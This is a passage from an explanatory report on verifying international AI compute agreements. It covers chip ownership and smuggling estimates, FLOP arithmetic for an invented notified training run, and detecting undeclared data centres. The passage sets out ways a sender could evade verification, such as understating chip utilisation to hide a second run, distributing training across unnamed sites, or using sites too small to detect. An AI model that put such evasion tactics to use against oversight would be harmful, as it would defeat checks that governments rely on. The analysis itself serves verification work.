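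Even the corrected figures are out of date. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* uses ownership data up to the end of 2025, when Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the total. The main suppliers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in that last quarter, based on the shares in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that quarterly sales grow by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, suppliers would have shipped another 22 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026, doubling the world's stock in nine months. The number of chips with no named owner would also have doubled if their share of the stock stayed the same.

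### Knowing the owner but not the location

Koopmanschap and Barten could trace 78% of the world's AI computing hardware to an owner, but Epoch had identified the buildings for only 15% of it. At least 12.7 million H100-equivalents therefore had a known owner but no known address. Epoch's survey of data centres covers only large sites with good public evidence, and a cloud company that reports how much it spent on chips has no reason to list where it put each one, so the missing addresses don't mean that anybody was hiding the chips.

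Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not cover where chips are located, and notes that American cloud companies often build data centres abroad. Customs records can show which country chips went to. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The corrected ownership figures put China's share at about 9%, so the two methods roughly agree.

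A chip's owner may not be its user, and Epoch attributes rented computing power to the cloud companies that own the hardware. Its separate estimates of who uses the chips, introduced in September 2026, cover only five large developers. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, particularly in South-East Asia, and these chips don't appear in Chinese import records. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that these companies rent the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s abroad, a third of the computing power they could use to train the most advanced models.

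Analysts can also count the same evidence twice, because some ownership figures are themselves estimated from data centres. For xAI's Colossus, Epoch's ownership data use the data centre's capacity as a stand-in for purchases. For OpenAI, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes converting megawatts into chips according to the mix of chip models Nvidia sold that year. If an analyst estimates a site's chips from its cooling towers and the ownership data agree, the two may match only because Epoch based its figure on the same site.

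### Smuggled chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have supplied some of the demand. Smugglers have a strong incentive to keep their sales out of the records, so analysts have to estimate how many smuggled chips are missing from them.

Epoch's 2026 study makes two estimates of chip smuggling into China. The first uses evidence from outside China, namely indictments and news reports from 2024 and 2025 about chips that left legitimate channels. These add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Half of the computing power comes from one case, in which US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. Epoch reduces the total because courts have not yet tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then raises the total to allow for undetected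 smuggling.

The allowance for undetected smuggling has by far the largest effect on the estimate. If 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the true total would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25%, about 190,000 at 80% and 1.5 million at 10%. Epoch's median detection rate is 25%, with a range of 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote. It bases the median partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling. Its resulting estimate of the total has a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

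The other estimate starts with sellers inside China, where reselling these chips is legal and vendors need to advertise. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100. Epoch multiplies a range for the number of vendors by a range for each vendor's yearly sales (about 200 to 12,000 chips), then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gives a median of 700,000, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

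Epoch combines the two estimates into a central figure of 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined range is narrower partly because Epoch averages random draws from each estimate, so a high draw from one often offsets a low draw from the other. This is reasonable only to the extent that the estimates' errors are independent, but several smuggling cases appear in both sets of evidence.

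An earlier estimate came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) collected evidence from six news outlets, including a single order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million. From such cases, CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch's median for the same year is 169,000, but the two estimates only weakly support each other because Epoch modelled the resale market largely on CNAS's method and used some of its ranges. A third estimate, ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, also started from the CNAS figure.

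Trade statistics provide more independent evidence. Analysts can compare one country's recorded exports with the other's recorded imports, which should roughly match. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Some of it could have innocent causes, such as goods that only pass through Malaysia or that the two customs services classify differently. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* points out that customs codes alone cannot distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops.

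Procurement records can prove individual purchases, but only on a small scale. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found in Chinese government records that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Although these records are strong evidence of those purchases, they are very weak evidence about the other few hundred thousand chips.

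### China's own chips and its 1,882 exaflops

Huawei makes most of China's advanced AI chips. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot obtain foreign memory. The Russian technology site ServerNews, citing Epoch, reports that the main obstacle is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the estimated computing capacity of Colossus 2.

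The South China Morning Post reported in April 2026 that China had 1,882 exaflops of national AI computing capacity. An exaflop here is 10¹⁸ operations per second. To convert the total into chips, an analyst has to know how many bits represent each number in those operations, because chips process shorter numbers faster. Manufacturers also sometimes double a chip's rated speed by assuming that it can skip many zeros, a feature called sparsity.

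| How the total counts operations | Peak speed of one H100, in operations per second | H100s needed for 1,882 exaflops |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, standard mode | 67 trillion | 28 million |
| 16-bit | 989 trillion | 1.9 million |
| 8-bit | 1,979 trillion | 950,000 |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 3,958 trillion | 480,000 |

The 16-bit reading best fits Epoch's estimates, which imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The 32-bit reading would give China more computing power than the whole world had at that time. The 8-bit readings would put China below Epoch's estimate of its legal imports and domestic production, which excludes smuggled chips. The 16-bit match may still be partly luck, because Epoch counts by 8-bit speed. A chip that equals an H100 at 16 bits but has no faster 8-bit mode would count as only about half an H100.

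Estimates also differ in what they include. ChinaTalk added up legal imports, smuggling, domestic production and cloud computing rented abroad, and reached about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. ServerNews reports that in October the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, put the total at 4.6 million, including about one million rented abroad. That leaves about 3.6 million inside China, nearly twice the official total from six months earlier if that total is read as 16-bit computing power. China may have added chips since then, or its official total may leave some out. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Chinese figures in Epoch's data on computing clusters as lower bounds because they cover only systems that Epoch could verify.

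ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* checks its supply-based total against an estimate of demand. It calculates that Chinese AI services and training need at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumes that only 20% of the country's chips are in use at any moment, which gives a total of 2.8 million. This is almost identical to the supply-based total, and the analysts did not share their numbers until both had finished. But the demand-based total depends heavily on the 20% assumption, and the article's own range of 10% to 30% would put it between 1.9 million and 5.6 million. In a companion article, ChinaTalk claims only that its number is right to within an order of magnitude.

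### Matching 100,000 chips to deliveries

How well these records can check the invented site's 100,000 H100-equivalents depends on who sent the notification. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents and Huawei 132,000, according to Voronoi. An American company's site using Nvidia chips would need about 3% of Nvidia's shipments for that quarter. That is less than the error in most estimates, so the national totals would look the same whether or not the site existed. A Chinese site full of Huawei chips would need about 76% of Huawei's shipments for the quarter. Analysts could check whether Huawei's other customers had received so many chips that too few were left for the site.

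The owner's accounts may be more useful than national totals. Megaspeed's imports cost about $34,000 per chip, and at that price 100,000 H100s would cost $3.4 billion. A listed company could hardly leave such a purchase out of its accounts, and a smaller company would probably have to borrow the money. Far fewer chips could supply the same computing power. Google's newest AI chips, which Broadcom supplies, average about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, so 40,000 of them would match 100,000 H100s. An analyst who searched the records for 100,000 chips would miss that delivery.

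The accounts still wouldn't show where the chips went. If a company with ten data centres bought 300,000 H100-equivalents, any one of them could contain 100,000 or none. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which is often a server assembler, and the chips may change hands again before anyone installs them.

Records also become available at very different times:

| Record | Example | Approximate delay |
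|---|---|---|
| Monthly exports | Analysts had Taiwan's March 2025 figures by mid-April | Two weeks |
| One supplier's quarterly shipments | Epoch AI estimated Broadcom's third-quarter shipments on 4 November 2026 | Five weeks |
| Ownership by company | Epoch AI published shares for the end of 2025 in mid-April 2026 | Three and a half months |
| Comparison of two countries' trade data | Epoch AI published the Malaysian gap for 2024–25 in September 2026 | Nearly nine months after the period ended |
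| Smuggling case | The Supermicro indictment concerned servers that reached China in April and May 2025 | Up to a year |

Chips running on 14 February were probably sold the previous autumn, since Epoch allows several months between a chip's sale and its use. Export statistics for that autumn would therefore be available when the message arrived. If Epoch kept to its 2026 timetable, ownership data for the same period would appear in April, about halfway through the training run. Evidence of smuggling might not emerge until long after the run ended in June.

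The American export rules issued on 16 November should shorten some of these delays, at least for the US government. According to ChinaTalk, they require a licence for advanced AI chips shipped to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments every month. Overseas data centres also need a licence to receive chips if they give Chinese companies access to the computing power of more than about 760 H100s. The US government would hold these records, so they would help it check a Chinese message but would do little to help China check an American one. Chinese analysts would have to rely mainly on company accounts and trade data unless the two governments agreed on a chip registry or location checks.

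## From a site's capacity to a claim about a training run

Images, heat and trade records can show that a site probably has the power and the chips that its government announced. The invented message also said that these chips would carry out a training run of about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP between 1 March and 9 June. To judge that claim, analysts first work out how much computing the site could do between those dates.

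total FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. No training run reaches that speed, because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for results from other chips. Large runs commonly achieve 30% to 50% of it. A hundred days is 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds, so 100,000 chips at 40% of peak would perform

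10⁵ × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

At 30% of peak the total is 2.6 × 10²⁶, and at 50% it is 4.3 × 10²⁶.

The operator knows what share of peak performance its chips achieved, but the receiver has to guess. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem in verification, because nobody can yet reliably predict what share a competent operator would reach with a given job and set of chips. A sender could use this uncertainty to hide a second run. If it reported a run of 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 30% of peak, but its chips worked at 50%, they would finish in 60 days instead of 100 and could perform another 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the remaining 40.

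The share of peak speed is also easy to confuse with the share of peak power. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model of competition between states over AI, assumes 80% for training and 40% for inference. It bases these figures on the power that working sites draw, and accounts separately for the time chips spend waiting for memory. An analyst who put 80% into the formula above would get 6.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twice the right answer.

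Training on 8-bit numbers would also double the total. If all 100,000 H100s ran at their full 8-bit speed for the entire hundred days, which no real run could manage, they would perform 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations, five times the notified figure. The site could not exceed that total in the same period, though some newer chips have a higher ceiling because they have faster modes for even shorter numbers. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP at the original 40% would take this site eight years.

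### Starting from power

A receiver who doubts the chip count can start with the electricity supply. At 130 MW for 2,400 hours, the site would use 312 GWh, which works out to about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per kilowatt-hour. Real consumption would be lower, since large AI sites average 60–80% of their capacity, or 187 to 250 GWh here. If the utility's records showed only 60 GWh, the announced run would be very hard to believe.

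Published assumptions about the power needed per chip differ. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100-equivalents with about 10 MW, or 1.0 kW each. An informal calculation in *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, allows 300 MW for 200,000 H100s, or 1.5 kW each. The invented message implies 1.3 kW each.

| Assumed power per H100 | Chips that 130 MW could supply | FLOP in 100 days at 40% of peak |
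|---|---|---|
| 1.0 kW (Koopmanschap and Barten) | 130,000 | 4.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 1.3 kW (the invented message) | 100,000 | 3.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 1.5 kW (*My picture of the present in AI*) | 87,000 | 3.0 × 10²⁶ |

Once the range of 30% to 50% of peak is included, the answer could be anywhere from 2.2 to 5.6 × 10²⁶. The figure for one generation of chips also doesn't apply to the next. According to *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026), xAI's Colossus 2 had roughly 770,000 chips in July 2026 and needed nearly 1 GW for computing, which again comes to about 1.3 kW per chip. But those chips are newer than the H100, so using the H100's speed would underestimate what Colossus 2 can do.

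### Outside estimates for the models of 2026

Researchers use the same formula to estimate how much computing went into models whose developers don't disclose it. Epoch AI estimates that the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Epoch expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 if trends continue. Its count covers only notable models that a developer has announced and whose training computation Epoch can estimate, so it misses any model a company trains but doesn't announce.

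Outside estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026 rest on little evidence. The LessWrong calculation gives about 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos and for a model nicknamed Spud. It assumes that each developer had 1 to 2 GW of computing in late 2025 and used 300 MW of it for three months, at 40% of 8-bit peak speed. Before rounding, the result is 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. It would be half that with 16-bit numbers.

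Nobody outside the companies measured the 300 MW, the three months or the 40%. The result is a sensible guess at how much computation such a company could have used, and there seems to be no more rigorous public estimate for these models. A receiver who compared a notified total with this estimate would be comparing one capacity calculation with another.

Guesses based on capacity or past growth can also be badly wrong. Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) quotes Epoch's estimates of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, only about a threefold increase. Training compute had grown roughly a hundredfold with each earlier generation. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for its initial training on text to continue that pattern. An analyst who relied on the pattern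 would have overestimated GPT-5's training compute about fifteenfold. The invented site could have done all of GPT-5's training in 19 days.

### The same electricity, other work

The site could therefore have done the announced run, but it could also have used the same hundred days and electricity for 34 separate runs of 10²⁵ FLOP each, or for answering customers' questions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) also lists climate simulation, molecular modelling and financial modelling as work that an observer cannot distinguish from training by power use alone.

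Knowing who owns a site doesn't show that it is being used for a frontier training run either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI hardware at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Many of the other users have no plans for a frontier model. The leading developers also need much of their computing to serve customers and test ideas in small runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides their computing between research, training and inference, but only by company, so an analyst can't use it to tell what a particular site was doing in a given month.

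*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) cites a forecast by the equipment maker Schneider Electric that inference will account for 85% of AI computing by 2028. If that is roughly right, a hot, busy data hall will usually be serving users rather than training a model.

Reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks, makes training even harder to distinguish from inference. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which is the same kind of work as answering users. Such a run counts as training under most definitions because it improves the model, but from outside it may look like inference. If a notification uses the term "training run" without mentioning this stage, each government can decide for itself whether to count it.

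The on-site power meter described earlier could help, but Kimpson and colleagues tested theirs on simulated sites where a single job used 90% of the computing power. They asked whether that job was training or inference. A hall that divides its chips among forty medium-sized experiments has no dominant job to classify.

Capacity figures are more useful for ruling a run out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this compute accounting, in which an operator shows what its chips did and the verifier checks whether enough chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. The invented site has 240 million chip-hours in a hundred days, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million of them at 40% of peak. If the operator could prove that three-quarters of its chip-hours went to other work, 60 million would remain. That is enough for 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% of peak, which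 is under a limit of 10²⁶, or 1.07 × 10²⁶ at 50%, which is over it. So even with good records, whether the verifier can rule out a forbidden run can depend on the share of peak the chips reach.

### Rented chips and what the landlord knows

Chinese companies can rent enough chips abroad for a large training run. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, cites a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was remotely using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. If each chip has a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second and runs at 40% of that peak, together they could pass 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's notification threshold, in about eight weeks. Carnegie also says that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres. A Chinese notification that covered only sites in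 China could describe each site accurately and still omit such runs.

A cloud provider can detect a training run much more easily than a satellite can. It already records how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how they are connected, because it needs this information for billing. Ansari reports that software trained on such records has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The customers in that test weren't trying to hide anything, and accuracy falls when a customer spreads one job over several providers.

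In June 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published a study of how cloud providers might detect large training runs. It uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what an opponent does, because a customer with something to hide will react to whatever the provider measures. According to Ansari, the study proposes measuring what share of a chip's instructions are multiply-accumulate operations, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. AI work consists mostly of these operations, so the measure should help to distinguish it from climate simulation. But inference also consists mostly of them, so the measure looks weaker at distinguishing training from inference, which matters most here.

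RAND also considers checks on who the customer is. These don't require a FLOP threshold but do require data that reveal the customer's identity and intentions, which a provider can collect far more easily than a foreign government can.

The study's example of a training run is small by today's standards. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kWh a day, an average of 150 kW. The invented site would use nearly 870 times as much at full power. No utility would have noticed BLOOM's training run among its other customers, and the provider would have been the only outsider with a realistic chance of detecting it.

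The provider may not tell anyone what it knows. CNAS (2026) wrote in June that American cloud companies had no binding duty to verify their customers or to pass what they knew to the government. Under the November export rules, the US government will learn more about who has access to chips overseas, but not which runs customers carry out on them.

### Runs spread across several sites

The ceiling of 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP applies to one site, and developers can exceed it by training a model across several. Rahman describes an earlier study which concluded that developers could link 23 large data centres with 4,800 kilometres of fibre and train one model on 10 GW. The links need not be fast. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, which was trained over the internet on computers that exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, compared with about once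 a second for chips in a single hall.

Suppose the invented run used three identical sites and the sender named only one. Every observation of the named site would fit the message, but the model would have been trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, three times the notified amount. Daley treats this as a problem of accounting and attribution, separate from detection. The receiver might have good images of all three sites and still not know that they were used for the same run.

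Distribution also makes it risky to ignore small sites. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a hundred days takes about 29,000 H100s running at 40% of peak, and 38 MW. A site with 8,000 chips could do the same run alone in a year, and several sites with 5,000 each could share it. Rahman's simulations suggest that many small sites could together exceed today's legal thresholds, though losing more efficiency as the number of sites rises.

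### More ability from the same computing

Governments care about FLOP mainly as a sign of what a model can do, but it is becoming a less reliable sign. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) describes how the cost of reproducing a known ability falls as chips improve, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. If, for illustration, better algorithms halved the necessary computing every year, matching the model from the 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP run would take 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year later and 8.5 × 10²⁵ the year after that. A government bound to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would not have to report the last of these.

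Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute longer on each question, typically by having it write out and check many intermediate steps. Daley points out that this can add abilities without a new training run. An operator who gave every question a hundred times as much computing would answer a hundredth as many questions on the same chips. The site would use about the same power, and no training notification would be required.

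### The verdict on the invented message

Suppose the checks in the last few sections all favoured the sender. The four cooling towers were cold in January and warm on every clear night from mid-February to June, and the owner's accounts show that it bought enough chips. In the table, "consistent" means that the evidence could have contradicted the claim but did not, and "untested" means that the evidence would have looked much the same if the claim were false.

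| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre stands at these coordinates | Confirmed | Images show the hall with its cooling towers, generators and substation |
| It has 130 MW of capacity | Consistent | The cooling equipment fits anything from 92 to 181 MW |
| It holds 100,000 H100-equivalents | Consistent | The power would support 63,000 to 114,000, but the owner may have installed its purchase elsewhere |
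| It has begun operating | Confirmed | Equipment that was cold has stayed warm for months, too long for tests with heaters and an expensive way to deceive |
| A training run started there on 1 March | Untested | Inference or small experiments would have kept the hall just as warm |
| The run used about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Consistent | The site could have done it in the time, whereas a claim of 10²⁸ would have failed |

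The last verdict concerns only what the hardware allows. If there was no run, the site's capacity is just as large.

When the message arrived, six claims at 90% each gave it a 53% chance of being accurate throughout. Say that the evidence has since made the location certain and raised the power, the chips and the entry into service to 95% each. If the two claims about the run stay at 90%, the chance for the whole message is now

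0.95³ × 0.9² ≈ 0.69.

Perfect knowledge of the building, its power supply and its chips would raise this figure only to 0.81. To raise it further, the receiver needs evidence about the run itself.

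## Looking for sites that were not declared

Suppose the sender of the invented message had declared ten data centres, and all ten had passed the checks on location, power and operation. This would be almost no evidence about whether it also had an undeclared eleventh (the likelihood ratio is close to 1), because a government hiding a site would describe the other ten as accurately as one that had declared everything.

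To check a declared site, an analyst orders an image of a few square kilometres and compares it with a claimed figure. A search for undeclared sites has to cover the whole country, and there is no claimed figure to compare with the images. Even at $15 per square kilometre, the bottom of the price range for commercial images, photographing all of China's roughly 9.6 million square kilometres once would cost $144 million, and new construction would soon make the images out of date. A government with its own satellites would not have to buy the images, but its analysts would still have to examine them.

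Open-source researchers mostly don't search this way. Epoch AI typically locates a site through public sources such as building permits, then studies it using satellite images. Its catalogue covers 96 AI data centres with a total of 15.1 GW of IT power, an average of 157 MW each. 404 Media points out that not all construction information is public, because state and local laws vary. The catalogue therefore misses some sites.

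The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief on ways to check AI agreements, argues that computing is easier to monitor than data or algorithms because large-scale development needs so much physical equipment. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten examined how much of this advantage remains as sites get smaller.

### Four sizes of site

The table follows their analysis, which allows about 1 kW per H100-equivalent. The last column is a separate calculation for H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak.

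| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | What else looks or behaves similarly | Can satellites find it if nobody hides it? | Time to perform 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Large factories and cryptocurrency mines | Yes | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, on a small building | 335 to 1,325 data centres, plus smelters, paper mills and chip factories | Mostly | 10 months |
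| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Roughly 1,300 to 30,000 data centres, plus hospitals, hotels and cold stores | Rarely | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, plus millions of commercial buildings | No | 80 years |

A 10 MW site looks different from a 1 MW site because of the economics of cooling. A cooling tower removes heat by evaporating water, which takes less electricity than cooling with air alone. But it needs pumps, pipes, water treatment and regular maintenance, so it pays for itself only at sites that produce a lot of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten put the threshold at 5 to 10 MW. Operators of smaller sites usually buy air-cooled chillers instead.

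In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings have central chillers, but those buildings contain 19% of commercial floor space, so a chiller on a mid-sized building attracts no attention. A site with 100 H100-equivalents can manage with packaged air-conditioning units, which 43% of commercial buildings have. Better pictures, such as drone photographs that show details a few centimetres across, would not help identify a site whose rooftop equipment is ordinary.

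Electricity demand becomes less distinctive in the same way. A utility would notice a customer that draws 10 MW day and night, but it has other customers like that. The 137 American cryptocurrency mines in the government's count average 75 MW each. The counts of data centres in the table come from a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim, who were only 70% confident in the range for sites above 10 MW. They thought it was probably too low because it missed many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves. An American analyst searching China would therefore have an especially poor idea of how many innocent data centres to expect.

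The smallest sites matter little for now if the concern is a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, since 1,000 H100s would need eight years to complete one. Smaller sites could matter more as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a run halved every year, as in the earlier illustration, then after a little over three years a site with 10,000 H100s could do what takes 100,000 today.

### Clymer's test

The evidence that satellite images can identify data centres as small as about 10 MW comes largely from one small study. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a classifier, a program that decides whether a satellite image shows a data centre. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 MW but missed all four below that size (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). One of the two smallest was a university's computing cluster.

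Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of larger sites in the sample, and a perfect score on thirty sites is much stronger evidence than a perfect score on ten. A classifier that finds only 74% of large data centres would have a 5% chance of finding ten out of ten, and one that finds 90% would have about the same chance of finding thirty out of thirty. The four misses are weak evidence too, because a classifier that finds half of all small sites would miss four in a row about 6% of the time.

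The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier's limit could be anywhere in that gap. The cooling argument gives a separate reason to expect the limit there, which makes the figure more believable than the test alone would. But Clymer could only test the program on known data centres, and an undeclared one might look different.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on a single analysis. They think it shows that 10 MW sites can be detected, but leave open whether more effort or an intelligence agency's methods could find smaller ones.

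### Three hundred false leads

They also don't report how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centres. In a search of a whole country, that number can matter more than the share of real sites found.

Take an invented case. A country has 30,000 buildings that might be data centres, and ten of them are undeclared AI sites. A detector recognises 90% of the real sites and wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings. It will flag nine of the ten sites, along with about 300 innocent buildings, so the chance that any one flagged building is an undeclared site is

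9 ÷ (9 + 300) ≈ 0.03.

The same detector would be excellent for checking a declared site. It is 90 times as likely to flag a real site as another building, so an analyst who started with even odds would be 99% sure after a flag that the site was real. In the search, the odds for each building start at about 1 to 3,000, and multiplying them by 90 gives a flagged building only a 3% chance of being a real site.

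Analysts can narrow the list with another kind of evidence. If thermal images confirmed 90% of the real sites and wrongly confirmed 5% of the other buildings, about eight real sites and 15 false leads would remain. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining independent methods for this reason. In practice, the methods may share some errors. The classifier could mislabel a food factory with a large refrigeration plant as a data centre, and the factory could also look warm and use a lot of power at night. More than 15 false leads would therefore probably remain.

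Ground sensors can detect the vibration and noise of compressors and fans, but only from near the building. They can help confirm a suspicion, but nobody could place them beside all 30,000 candidates. For the smallest sites, even listing candidates is impractical, because a 1% false-alarm rate across two million ordinary buildings would produce 20,000 false leads.

### How many chips could be missing

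An undeclared site needs chips, so the number of chips that analysts cannot trace limits how much computing a government could hide. Using records of sales and ownership, analysts cannot match about 4.5 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents produced to a named company. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing could reduce this to around a million, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

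A site with a million H100-equivalents would need about 1 GW of power, which would make it among the largest in the world and easy to find by satellite. The same chips would be much harder to find if they were divided among a hundred buildings with 10,000 each. Chip records therefore limit the total amount of computing that can be hidden, and satellite searches limit how much of it can be in one place.

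The limit of a million is uncertain because it depends on a judgement about how many more chips analysts could trace, and because the world's stock has probably doubled since the end of 2025, when the ownership data stop. It also assumes that chips with a known owner are not at a hidden site, although researchers have matched only 15% of the world's AI computing to particular buildings. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's central estimate for China would alone be enough for 66 sites with 10,000 each.

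If governments tracked every new chip from the factory onwards, they would only have to search for chips that already existed when tracking began. Without such tracking, the maximum amount of computing that could be hidden grows each year as more chips are made.

### Staff, suppliers and whistleblowers

A person who knows about an undeclared site can give its location, so investigators can check it without having to search for it. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues ways to enforce a halt to such research. In it, he informally ranks whistleblowers first among eight measures against covert projects. He suggests secure and anonymous reporting channels, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. He cites the SEC, the American financial regulator, as a model for rewards. It pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more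 than $2 billion since 2010. A reward may attract fewer people in a country where reporting to a foreign government means a long prison sentence.

The number of people involved makes a large difference. Assume, purely for illustration, that each person on a secret project has a 0.2% chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. With 500 people, the chance that at least one does so is

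1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

With 50 people, the chance is only about 10%, so smaller sites tend to be harder to find through people as well as through images. The real chances are not independent, because colleagues share the same loyalties and fear the same punishment.

Intelligence agencies can also watch for researchers who change jobs or stop publishing. Scher puts the number of people relevant to frontier AI development in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for an agency to follow many of them. He expects AI systems to take over much of the research, which would leave fewer people to watch or interview. Much of the research also needs no large site. He cites a study of the algorithmic improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them on fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find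 every cluster that small, though testing whether an idea works at a larger scale takes more chips.

Suppliers leave records, but each one usually reveals only a few of the chips moving along a supply route. C4ADS used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy roughly 400 chips at the price Megaspeed paid. An investigator who followed such a route to its end might find a hidden site, but most buyers are probably universities and ordinary companies.

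Human sources also produce false alarms. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, informants described weapons programmes that did not exist, and the American and British governments believed them. A tip about a secret data centre needs an independent check, such as an image showing whether the named building has enough cooling for one.

### Would a large secret project be found?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, gives one of the most detailed optimistic answers. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and let each other audit their data centres. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, reports in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group expects the two governments to track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide,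 and customer records would lead to many of the others. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, give a similar figure, saying that about 99% of AI computing is in large data centres that governments could declare.

The small remainder could still be a lot of computing. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post from the same group, quotes its estimate that if China started a year before the agreement, it could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing (80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The comment gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, enough for 15 sites with 100,000 each. A reply on the same page says this figure does not yet account for the chance of detection.

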